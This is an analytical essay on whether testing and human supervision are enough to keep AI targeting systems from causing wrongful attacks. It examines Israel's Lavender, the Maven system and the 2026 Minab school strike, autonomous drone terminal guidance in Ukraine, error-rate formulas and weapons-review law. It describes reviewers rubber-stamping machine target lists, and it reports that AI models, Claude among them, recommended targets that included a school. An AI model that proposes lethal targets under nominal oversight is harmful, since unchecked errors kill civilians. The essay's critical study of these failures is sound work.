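Israel's army has used at least two decision-support systems to generate targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Intelligence officers told the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender scores residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

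The main allegations about Lavender come from Abraham's article *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, for which he interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. They also said that the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct.

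One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch the error if the model marked a woman, but not if it marked a male civilian. If the reported error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. That figure depends on what the checkers counted as correct.

Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. With 34 reviewers on duty around the clock, the longer reviews would take 15 days. An army with thousands of intelligence staff could manage that. If the officers' account is right, the army chose to keep the reviews short, although longer ones would have helped only if the reviewers had independent information.

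The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Nobody outside the military has been able to audit the software or the reviews. The military acknowledges that Lavender exists, but the tool's function, its error rate and the length of the reviews remain in dispute.

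Later reporting focused more on the limits that commanders set. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars, many strikes could go ahead only if officers judged that no civilian would be hurt. The order also covered many lower-ranking fighters whom the army had not previously prioritised. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed but said that its forces had acted lawfully.

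Abraham's sources also said that commanders chose the score at which someone became a target, and that lowering it added people with weaker links to Hamas, such as police and civil defence workers. A reviewer who applied the lower cut-off faithfully would approve these people because they counted as targets under the instructions.

The permitted number of civilian deaths can matter more than the model's accuracy. In a hypothetical case, an army carries out 100 strikes on men at home, and each strike kills five other people. If the model is right every time, the strikes kill 500 bystanders. If it is wrong about ten of the men, the strikes also kill those ten, who should not have been targets. Perfect testing and unhurried review could save the ten men and the 50 bystanders killed with them, but not the 450 bystanders killed in the other 90 strikes.

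The Times also reported that the army sometimes estimated how many civilians remained in a building using a simple model based on how many mobile phones were still active in the surrounding area. Because the model averaged over an area, it could easily miss a family in a neighbourhood that most people had left, particularly if the family had taken in relatives.

If Abraham's sources are right, human review of Lavender's lists was close to a formality. It may also be true, as the Times emphasizes, that commanders had estimated and accepted many of the deaths in advance. Better supervision of the software would address the first problem, but preventing deaths that commanders were willing to accept would require different orders.

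### Maven and the school in Minab, 2026

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the Maven Smart System's role in the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield, then identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed attack routes and munitions. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the Pentagon, puts the number of US strikes at 13,500 and states that Maven supported almost all of them.

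According to The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents, but agrees that Maven itself could suggest targets and help rank them.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the places hit on the first day. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. It reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156 dead, and Iranian state media gave a figure of 168.

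The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the attack. However, Admiral Cooper of US Central Command told Congress in May that it "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose and that "mistakes are made".

The missiles hit their intended target, but the building had been misidentified. The UN experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Amnesty found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 other structures in a neighbouring compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force.

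#### What the reviewers could have seen

According to Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, the compound would have been a deliberate target, which staff choose in advance, and probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Military lawyers normally scrutinize this list, and human reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images taken at different times. It is not known whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

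Satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance, and public sources, including Iranian business listings, showed a school at the site. But a reviewer who looked only at the recent image and the military's own record had little reason to doubt that the building belonged to the compound. Either the independent information did not reach the reviewers or they did not use it.

Several accounts attribute the strike to old records. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that a preliminary inquiry pointed to a US strike, probably caused by an intelligence error. The New York Times had reported that outdated targeting data may have been responsible. The Decoder, citing a later Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems were not connected to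 one another. Someone had noticed the problem, which is one of the four steps a supervisor must complete, but the warning never led anyone to stop the strike.

Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that, according to the UN mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not sufficiently verify it. This differs from the explanation based on an old database entry, though both could be true if US officers received a report about a commander and then used an old record to decide which buildings were military. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school.

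In both accounts, people failed to verify the target. The mission also concluded that US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. US officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information, and the White House later rejected its report.

#### Whether AI played a part

No published evidence shows that a targeting model classified the school as a military building. Albergotti's sources blame the people who gathered the intelligence and analysed the satellite photographs. Many models in the Vals AI tests marked this same school as a target, so Albergotti is too confident when he argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. His reasons are that AI can compare images closely and take in far more information. Software that compares old and new images might still have detected the new walls, but someone would have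 had to run it.

A more serious allegation is that some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. It appears in a Bloomberg investigation, summarized by EconoTimes, that drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They also said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Such excessive trust would be automation bias, although the recommendation itself may have repeated a mistake that people made years before.

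These claims are plausible and specific, but they come second-hand from anonymous sources. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers had demanded the Pentagon's findings. On 26 November, more than four months after that demand, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released them. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person may have trusted a bad recommendation.

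Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the reasonable middle position that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. For example, if one record in 1,000 is out of date and staff use the list to plan ten strikes a day, they will use an outdated record once every 100 days on average. At 1,000 strikes a day, they will use one every day on average. The error rate is the same, but there is much less time to find each error before somebody acts on it.

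#### The safeguards at Minab

The Bloomberg investigation reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration had ended a programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one by July 2026.

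If a specialist needs 20 minutes to check a target against recent images and public records, checking 1,000 targets takes about 333 hours, which is just over four working days for ten people or about 42 for one. The compound was probably on a target list long before the war, so there may have been time to check it, and the speed of the first day's strikes does not by itself explain why nobody checked it.

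Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not have exposed the problem either. Testers can measure how well a model recognizes a launcher without discovering that a database still labels a school as a barracks. To find that fault, they would have to test the whole process, for instance by adding records of buildings whose use has changed and counting how many reach the final target list.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The AI will help only if it checks recent images and public sources that the original analysts did not use. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He thinks the greatest risk is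 that nobody checks the results afterwards, because without those checks a military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish attacks alone

Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose their radio link just before they strike, because of jamming or because hills and buildings block the signal as they descend. Engineers on both sides have responded with software for the last part of the flight. The operator finds a target on the video feed and locks onto it. The software then tracks the target and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

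In a study for the think tank CSIS of Ukraine's autonomous drones, Kateryna Bondar (2025) reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Armies facing heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to want such software.

The operator of such a drone picks the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but nobody can correct a mistake once the link fails. At 20 metres a second, a drone that loses contact 500 metres from its target flies unsupervised for 25 seconds. During that time soldiers may surrender, a bus may pull up beside the target, or the software may switch to a similar vehicle after a tree blocks its view.

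Failures in practice are hard to establish. The operator usually loses video when the link to the drone drops, so even the unit that launched it may not know what it hit unless another drone is watching. Manufacturers publish successful strikes and have little reason to publish unsuccessful ones. Without a reliable count of wrong strikes, there is little evidence for either a low or a high error rate.

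Until the drone locks onto a target, an operator can supervise it as well as any other piloted drone. After the link fails, safety depends on the operator's original choice of target and on how well testers have examined the tracking software. In Anthropic's drone simulation, clutter and camouflage sharply reduced the number of hits, which suggests that results from a clear test range would not reliably predict performance at the front line. Testers would also have to record what the drone hits when it misses its target, because a drone that crashes in a field is much less dangerous than one that hits another car.

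Some drones reportedly go further and choose targets themselves. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets using AI. Neither source is independent, since Saker sells the Scout and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Their statements are good evidence that such drones exist, but weaker evidence of how often the drones have selected targets in combat without a person.

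Both sides also fly drones that an operator can supervise despite jamming. These drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries video and commands, so the operator can watch and steer until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break, so it cannot fully replace software that finishes the attack.

### What the cases can show

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often supervision fails, because people investigate attacks that went badly, and when a supervisor rejects a bad recommendation there is no attack to investigate. Suppose that two armies each carry out ten wrong strikes. Their records would look the same from outside even if supervisors in one army had stopped 990 other mistakes, a catch rate of 99%, and supervisors in the other had stopped only ten, a catch rate of 50%.

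The Patriot inquiry was unusual in publishing the number of sorties as well as the shootdowns, but the public still does not know how many times an operator looked at a false alarm and correctly held fire.

Successful interventions occasionally become public. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. His superiors kept the incident secret, and it became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. This was a warning system rather than a targeting model, but the case shows how long a successful intervention can stay hidden, especially when disclosing it would reveal faulty equipment.

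Secrecy also makes it hard to judge accounts of the disasters that do become public. An official who leaks details of a bad strike may want to protect the software or the analysts, and a reader usually cannot tell which. This is a reason for caution about both the sources who blame people for Minab and those who blame excessive trust in Maven.

A single well-documented case can still disprove a general claim. Vincennes shows that people can make the wrong decision even when the machine gives them the right data, and the loss of the Hornet shows that having an operator at the console does not guarantee that a weapon is under control. None of the cases can show that the machine would have done better alone. To compare the machine's decisions with those of its human reviewers, a military would have to publish how many recommendations the reviewers rejected and how many of those rejections later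 proved correct, which it could do without identifying targets.

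## When testing and supervision together are enough

The record of past wars does not show how often supervisors stop mistakes, and even a complete record would not show how often they must stop them for an army's safeguards to be enough. That depends on the standard used, and people who argue about these weapons use at least four.

### Four standards

One standard is that a system and its supervisors should do no worse than people doing the same task without it. Engineers can meet this standard, and it doesn't rule out an improvement merely for being imperfect. But it allows the system to be as faulty as whatever it replaces. If an army's analysts misidentify one target in ten, a system that misidentifies one in eleven passes.

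A government could instead set an absolute limit on wrongful attacks, meaning attacks on people or objects that were not lawful targets, such as one in every 1,000 attacks or ten in a campaign. The law of war does not set this number, so somebody has to choose it. Sari explains that the states negotiating Additional Protocol I rejected an absolute duty to ensure that every target was military, and settled on a duty to do everything feasible to verify it. National manuals differ on how certain an attacker must be. Norway's permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while those of France and Spain require reasonable certainty.

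These thresholds apply to single decisions and do not limit the total number of wrongful attacks. An army that struck 10,000 targets, each with a 60% chance of being lawful, would meet Norway's threshold every time and could expect 4,000 wrongful attacks. Nobody intends that result, and the duty to take feasible precautions would prevent many of these attacks.

Under the ICRC's standard of foreseeability, a commander must be able to anticipate and limit what the weapon will do. In the ICRC's view, this means using it only against types of target whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. A low average error rate does not meet this standard by itself. Suppose one weapon attacks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 selections for no known reason, while another does so once in 100, but only when the vehicle is towing a trailer. A commander can keep the second weapon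 away from farm roads but can do nothing about the first weapon's unexplained errors.

The ICRC also doubts that a commander could adequately anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose behaviour engineers can describe only with probabilities. Applied to all weapons, that standard seems too strict, because gunners can predict artillery fire only as a spread of likely impacts. But shells scatter around a point an officer chose, and the amount of scatter stays about the same from week to week, while a targeting model's mistakes depend on which people and vehicles happen to pass by.

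Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to make precise the demand of many states and campaigners that people should understand, direct and answer for each use of force. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also do so when the facts are different. If there were children at the target, for example, the system should register them and the attack should stop. One of their examples is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. The classifier was not tracking the animals, since it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

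Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. If no single person does both, the condition fails, even if everyone acted in good faith. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

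An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both. They also do not specify how reliable the tracking must be for a given purpose, so a numerical threshold has to come from another source.

Foreseeability comes first because an army must know roughly how often a system will fail in its intended use before it can check the system against a numerical limit or compare it with people. In the cases below, testing and supervision count as enough if those who field the system have good evidence that wrongful attacks will stay under a limit they would defend in public, existing methods would do no better, and someone who understands the system is accountable for its use.

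### How many mistakes get through

If a system makes *N* selections, a share *e* of them are wrong, and supervisors have a catch rate of *c*, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

If a model makes 10,000 selections, 1% of them wrong, and supervisors catch 90% of the errors, 10 wrongful attacks get through. If supervisors of the same model see only the data that misled it and catch 30%, 70 get through.

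A more accurate system can still make as many mistakes if it is used on a larger scale. In a hypothetical example, an army replaces analysts who choose targets by hand with a model that is wrong a fifth as often.

| Method | Selections | Share wrong | Catch rate | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| Model, careful review | 10,000 | 1% | 80% | 20 |
| Model, hurried review | 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 70 |

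If the system selects twice as many targets with the same error rate *e*, and reviewers catch the same share *c* of the errors, wrongful attacks double. If selections rise tenfold, *e* × (1 − *c*) has to fall to a tenth to keep the total the same. That is hard because reviewers who receive ten times as many recommendations have less time for each and will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

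The army could reply that each of its selections is still safer than before, and that if it had to strike all 10,000 targets sooner or later, the analysts' methods would have led to 100 wrongful attacks. That reply works only if the model's targets replace ones that the analysts would have chosen anyway. In Gaza, the Israeli army probably attacked many people and places it would otherwise have left alone, since it reportedly began to strike lower-ranking fighters whom it had not previously prioritised.

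The formula also counts attacks, not deaths, so it leaves out bystanders killed in attacks on lawful targets.

### Shared blind spots

Multiplying the two rates assumes that supervisors catch the model's actual mistakes as well as they caught the mistakes they were tested on. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) examines a similar assumption for radiologists whose software marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The chance that both the software and the radiologist miss a cancer is the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when films that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

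The same mathematics applies to targeting. For each object, let *e* be the chance that the model gets it wrong and *m* the chance that the supervisor would miss that mistake. The share of selections that end in a wrongful attack is then

average *e* × average *m* + cov(*e*, *m*).

Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 selections come from clear images and 1,000 from hazy ones. The model makes 10 mistakes on the clear images and 90 on the hazy ones, which is 1% overall. A supervisor misses 5% of the mistakes in clear images and 55% of those in hazy ones. Testers who plant false recommendations evenly across the images will measure a miss rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%, or 10%, and will predict 10 wrongful attacks. The actual number is 10 × 0.05 + 90 × 0.55, or 50. The covariance between the model's error rate and the supervisor's miss rate accounts for the other 40. To get a realistic catch rate, the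 testers should have planted most of their errors in hazy images, where the model makes most of its mistakes.

Testing can miss the same mistakes that supervisors miss. People usually label test images by looking at them. If a labeler misidentifies a van with a ladder on its roof, the test will score the same mistake by the model as correct. Supervisors are therefore more likely to miss the mistakes that testing missed than other mistakes. Testers can avoid this by using vehicles they have identified on the ground.

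Events in war can weaken both safeguards at once. A surprise offensive may bring vehicles that the tests did not include and overwhelm the reviewers with recommendations. Jamming can spoil the data that a weapon receives and cut the link that its supervisor needs to stop it. An outdated database may supply both the recommendation and the record that a reviewer checks it against, as may have happened at Minab.

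Strigini and colleagues also raise the possibility that a designer should sometimes accept a less accurate machine if its failures differ more from those of its users. Suppose one model is wrong in 1% of its selections, and supervisors catch half of its mistakes. Another is wrong in 2%, but its mistakes are so obvious that supervisors catch 90% of them. The first model leads to wrongful attacks in 0.5% of selections and the second in 0.2%, so the less accurate model is safer under supervision.

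### When nobody knows the error rate

For failures that the army foresees, it can estimate *e* and *c*. For unanticipated ones it can estimate neither.

Planners might guess the model's error rate. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the model is wrong in 0.1% of its selections, and a 10% chance that an undiscovered flaw makes it wrong in 10%. If supervisors catch 90% of the errors in either case, the planners can expect about 11 wrongful attacks in 10,000 selections. But the actual number will be about 1 if there is no flaw and about 100 if there is. The expected number also depends almost entirely on the guess about the flaw. If the planners had put its probability at 1%, they would have expected about 2 wrongful attacks, and they could not have used any test result to determine which guess was better.

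*N* is the only term that a commander can set directly. A munition with a single warhead can make at most one wrongful attack, although that attack may kill many people. If an army fields 20 of these munitions with a new model, and finds out what each one hit before fielding more, there can be at most 20 wrongful attacks in that time. This reduces the risk, but the people near those strikes would still be test subjects, which Human Rights Watch objects to.

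### Conditions that favour sufficiency

Wood and colleagues observe that people can rarely judge from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. Seven conditions matter most in making testing and supervision enough, and each affects either a term in the formula or the evidence for that term.

The share of wrong selections is lowest when the target is a distinctive military object and few civilians are nearby. The ICRC's example is a weapon that searches for the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. A weapon that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Such trucks also stop being lawful targets once soldiers stop using them, so the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW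 Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) rates the risk of hitting a protected object as significantly lower for weapons used against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A weapon like Harpy can detect a radar by its emissions, which are its defining feature, so it does not need the proxy features on which SPICE-250 relies.

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of targets the weapon selects and keep it in conditions like those of its tests. A commander may be able to predict what will be on a stretch of road for the next hour, but not for the next week. The tests also have to match the planned use, down to the season, the sensor and the enemy's likely disguises. The model must not change between tests, so that the results still apply to the version in service.

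The share of errors a supervisor catches depends on having independent information and enough time to abort. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a person who must choose the next step can still limit the damage from a mistake. They lose that chance if they are too late or out of reach, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may operate without communications and faster than a commander can intervene.

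Some of these conditions can compensate for others. A weapon that nobody can recall may be acceptable if nothing civilian is within its reach, and slow, well-informed review can make up for a mediocre model. Tests that match how the weapon will be used are harder to replace, because without them nobody knows how much the other conditions have to compensate for.

| Condition | Ship's defence against missiles | Drone hunting tanks out of contact | Selecting people in a city |
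|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive military object | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Few civilians | Usually | Depends on the place | No |
| Limited area and duration | Yes | If the commander sets limits | Seldom |
| Tests that match the use | Largely | Possible | Hardly possible |
| Independent information | Some | Only before contact ends | Scarce |
| Time to abort | Seconds | None | Only with decision support |
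| Frozen model | Easy | Possible | Hard, as behaviour changes |

### A ship's defence against missiles

A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. The crew has no time to investigate it, so they are unlikely to catch any single mistaken shot. Supervision is most useful earlier, when the captain decides whether to switch on the gun's automatic mode, in which direction, and for how long. Operators can then suspend automatic mode if a helicopter approaches.

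Testing and supervision together are usually enough for a system that defends a warship against missiles. Few civilian objects fly fast and low towards a warship, and the ones that might, such as light aircraft, are rare on the open sea. Testers can fire target drones at the system from many angles, and an engagement lasts seconds and takes place within a few kilometres of the ship. People working without the machine would often be too slow to stop the missile, so the system easily passes the comparison with human performance. A failure to fire could also kill the whole crew.

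In a crowded strait under an air corridor, the crew also needs the kind of independent information about air traffic that the Patriot crew lacked in 2003 before the captain switches the gun to automatic. Testing and supervision are not enough there without it. If engineers replaced the gun's written rules with a learned model, they would have to test the gun again, because decades of safe operation under the old rules would be little evidence that the new model was safe.

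### A drone hunting tanks out of contact

Here the army launches drones that search for tanks and attack them after the radio link has failed. Nobody can stop a mistake, so *c* is zero and the expected number of wrongful attacks is *N* × *e*. If the drones make 500 selections and 2% are wrong, the army can expect 10 wrongful attacks. Suppose that piloted drones would pick the wrong target 5% of the time, and that supervisors would stop 80% of those mistakes. The piloted drones would then cause 5 wrongful attacks in 500 selections. To do as well, the autonomous drones must pick the wrong target no more than 1% of the time.

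An army could demonstrate that with about 300 independent selections and no mistakes, which is affordable with cheap drones. But the trials have to include the same mix of vehicles as the battlefield. In the earlier example of a busy road, more than half of the model's selections were wrong. The same model would be wrong only about 1% of the time in an evacuated area with as many abandoned civilian vehicles as military ones.

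A tank is about as distinctive as a land target can be, but some military vehicles are still hard to tell apart. Some armoured ambulances share a hull with troop carriers. In Ukraine both armies use tanks of the same Soviet designs, so a drone may attack its own side.

A rule that the drone must break off whenever it detects civilians nearby would help if a bus pulled up beside a tank, but not if the model mistook the bus itself for a tank, because the drone would check for civilians with the same camera and possibly the same model. A scout's report before launch is more independent, but it goes out of date. In half an hour, a column moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 15 kilometres, and a family may drive into the area.

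Testing can therefore be enough without supervision only within narrow limits. The army would have to confine the drone to a small area that civilians have left and that scouts have just checked. It would also have to limit the search to minutes, use the exact model it tested, and make the drone disarm itself if it finds nothing. An army that sent the same drone to search inhabited countryside for a day would have no good reason to expect few wrongful attacks.

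### A system that selects people in a city

Nearly every condition fails when the targets are people in a city. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on motive as well as behaviour. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses his protection for as long as he does so, but he keeps it if he steals for personal gain. Camera footage of the theft would not show which motive he had. Even gestures of surrender are ambiguous, since states disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate.

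Suppose a decision-support system selects 5,000 people and 10% of them are not lawful targets. To limit wrongful attacks to 10, reviewers would have to catch 98% of the 500 mistakes. If they have only the phone records the model used and catch 30%, 350 wrongful attacks will go ahead. Even these figures would be uncertain, because testers seldom have a reliable list of the fighters in a real city.

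*Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses the reported 20-second checks in Gaza, which mainly confirmed that a target was male, as an example of officers who were present in the process but did not control it. According to Sari, the US military's law of war manual does not allow an attack on someone solely because he is a man of military age. In a 2006 case on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "most thoroughly verified" information about the identity and activity of the civilian the army meant to attack.

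A decision-support system can still be used safely here if it only suggests whom to investigate. Analysts would then have to establish each person's status from sources the model did not use, and drop the case if they could not. The protection would come from the investigation, and a wrong suggestion would mostly waste the analysts' time. However, if each investigation takes two working days, 200 analysts need 50 days to get through the 5,000 names. An army that adopted the software for its speed would lose most of that advantage.

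No realistic combination of testing and supervision would be enough for an autonomous weapon that selects people in a city. Better cameras and larger models would reduce some mistakes, but they would not reveal why a man is carrying a rifle. Nobody investigates between selection and attack, and a person's status can change in the seconds before the strike. The ICRC adds that if armies used many weapons that could not recognize wounded or surrendering people, the weapons might leave no survivors, which could violate the ban on denying quarter.

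### The comparison with human soldiers

Human soldiers are also biased and unpredictable. They get tired and frightened, and some take revenge. Nobody can tell what a soldier will do by inspecting his brain, just as an engineer can't tell what a model will do by reading its parameters. People aboard the Vincennes misread correct data, and by most accounts human errors led to the strike on the school in Minab. Requiring thousands of trials of a machine can therefore seem unfair when armies give rifles to 19-year-olds after a few months of training.

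The objection is a good answer to anyone who wants machines to be perfect, but it does not show that any particular machine is better than the people it would replace. It also leaves out differences that affect the risk. A flaw in a model affects every copy, while a soldier's bias affects only that soldier's decisions. A court can try a soldier for a reckless shooting, but after a similar mistake by a machine, it may find that a programmer and a commander each reasonably relied on the other.

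People are also easier to correct because they respond to reasons. An officer can tell a platoon that the herders in this valley carry rifles, and the soldiers can act on it that afternoon. Engineers would have to collect images and retrain most targeting models to make the same correction. Newer models that accept written instructions narrow this gap, though an army would need to test how reliably they follow such a warning when the images seem to contradict it.

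A fair comparison would give the same cases to people working alone, to the machine working alone, and to people working with the machine. Each would have the information and time available in real operations and would follow the same rules of engagement. The testers would independently establish what every target was. They would count wrongful selections, missed targets and attacks on friendly forces, and break down the results by place and by group of people. They would also report the total number of wrongful attacks at the pace the army would actually use each method, because a method with a lower error rate can still produce more wrongful attacks if it is used more often.

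Such a trial would need about 2,300 independent cases for each method to distinguish reliably between error rates of 1% and 2%, by the usual statistical standards. It would also be hard to make realistic. Strigini and colleagues describe a mammography trial that used a much higher proportion of cancers than occurs in the population, to keep the trial reasonably short, and warn that this may have changed how the radiologists behaved. Similarly, soldiers who see a planted civilian in one of every five test images would probably be more alert than they would be several months into a war.

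No military appears to have published a comparison of this kind, and the published evidence is fragmentary. Bloomberg's figures, in which soldiers recognized tanks more reliably than Maven did, describe older models and leave out false alarms. The aircraft-identification experiments measured how people respond to advice, not how well a real targeting model performs. Investigations of civilian deaths identify some human errors but seldom report how many decisions were correct, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

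In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the British campaign group Article 36 argues that imagined benefits for civilians should not outweigh the harm seen in real conflicts, where it finds more attacks and "scant human evaluation". This evidence does not fully support its conclusion that states should halt AI-based target recommendations, since the results of rushed use do not show how careful use would turn out. But Article 36 is right that an army claiming its machine is safer than its soldiers should provide the evidence, because armies own the systems, run the trials and keep the strike records.

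## What current and proposed rules require

An army that owns a targeting system, tests it and keeps the strike records will usually show outsiders its evidence only if a rule requires it to, and few rules do. The main rules in force are Additional Protocol I's requirement to review weapons and, in the United States, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Both leave the checking to the government that wants the weapon. A Senate committee has proposed putting more of the American rules into law, and the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have spent years drafting an international instrument.

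### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every party to the treaty that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal check, made before the weapon is used, is called a weapons review. Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain are parties to the treaty. The United States and Israel are not, though Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

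The article is a single sentence and doesn't specify who should conduct the review, what evidence they need or what error rate is too high. If the reviewers conclude that the law would forbid every use, the state may not use the weapon. If the law would forbid only some uses, commanders need orders that rule those out. No international body sees the review and the state doesn't have to publish it, so if a government breached the treaty by skipping the review, other governments would probably never find out.

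Reviewers of a weapon with a targeting model need test results for each type of target, place and group of people, because the weapon behaves differently around different people and objects. They also need to know its planned uses and how often supervisors catch mistakes. Reviewers of a rifle can work mostly from its design and ballistic tests, because it behaves much the same whatever a soldier points it at.

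Lawyers cannot judge such evidence alone. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on the legal and engineering issues in these reviews, recommends that developers learn the relevant law and that lawyers learn how troops will use the weapon so they can help write practical guidelines for it. A lawyer who reads that a model is 90% accurate may not ask how rare the targets will be. An engineer may not know that a soldier who has laid down his rifle to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and so may never test whether the model can recognize a surrender.

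On the usual reading of Article 36, reviewers consider the normal use that the state expects at the time of the review, so a thorough review can miss a failure that nobody expected.

Frequent updates make the procedure harder still. If a review takes 12 weeks and engineers retrain the model every week, 12 newer versions will exist by the time the lawyers approve one. In practice, the lawyers would have to approve a range of behaviour, such as an error rate below a set limit on a fixed set of tests, and hold a new review only when an update falls outside that range.

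Small changes can then add up unnoticed. Suppose the model starts with an error rate of 1%, each update adds 0.1 percentage points, and the rules require a new review only if a version is more than 0.2 points worse than the one before it. After ten updates, the error rate has doubled without triggering a review. If the rules instead compare each version with the last one the lawyers reviewed, the third update triggers a review.

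By the usual statistical standards, testers need about 43,000 independent cases for each version of a system to distinguish reliably between error rates of 1% and 1.2%. They need fewer if they run both versions on the same images. Testers can get tens of thousands of cases from stored images but not from live trials.

A weapon that keeps learning after activation could begin to behave outside its approved range in the middle of a mission. Unless engineers can limit what it learns, troops may be using a weapon that behaves differently from the one lawyers approved.

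### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive permits autonomous weapons but sets conditions for building and fielding them. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

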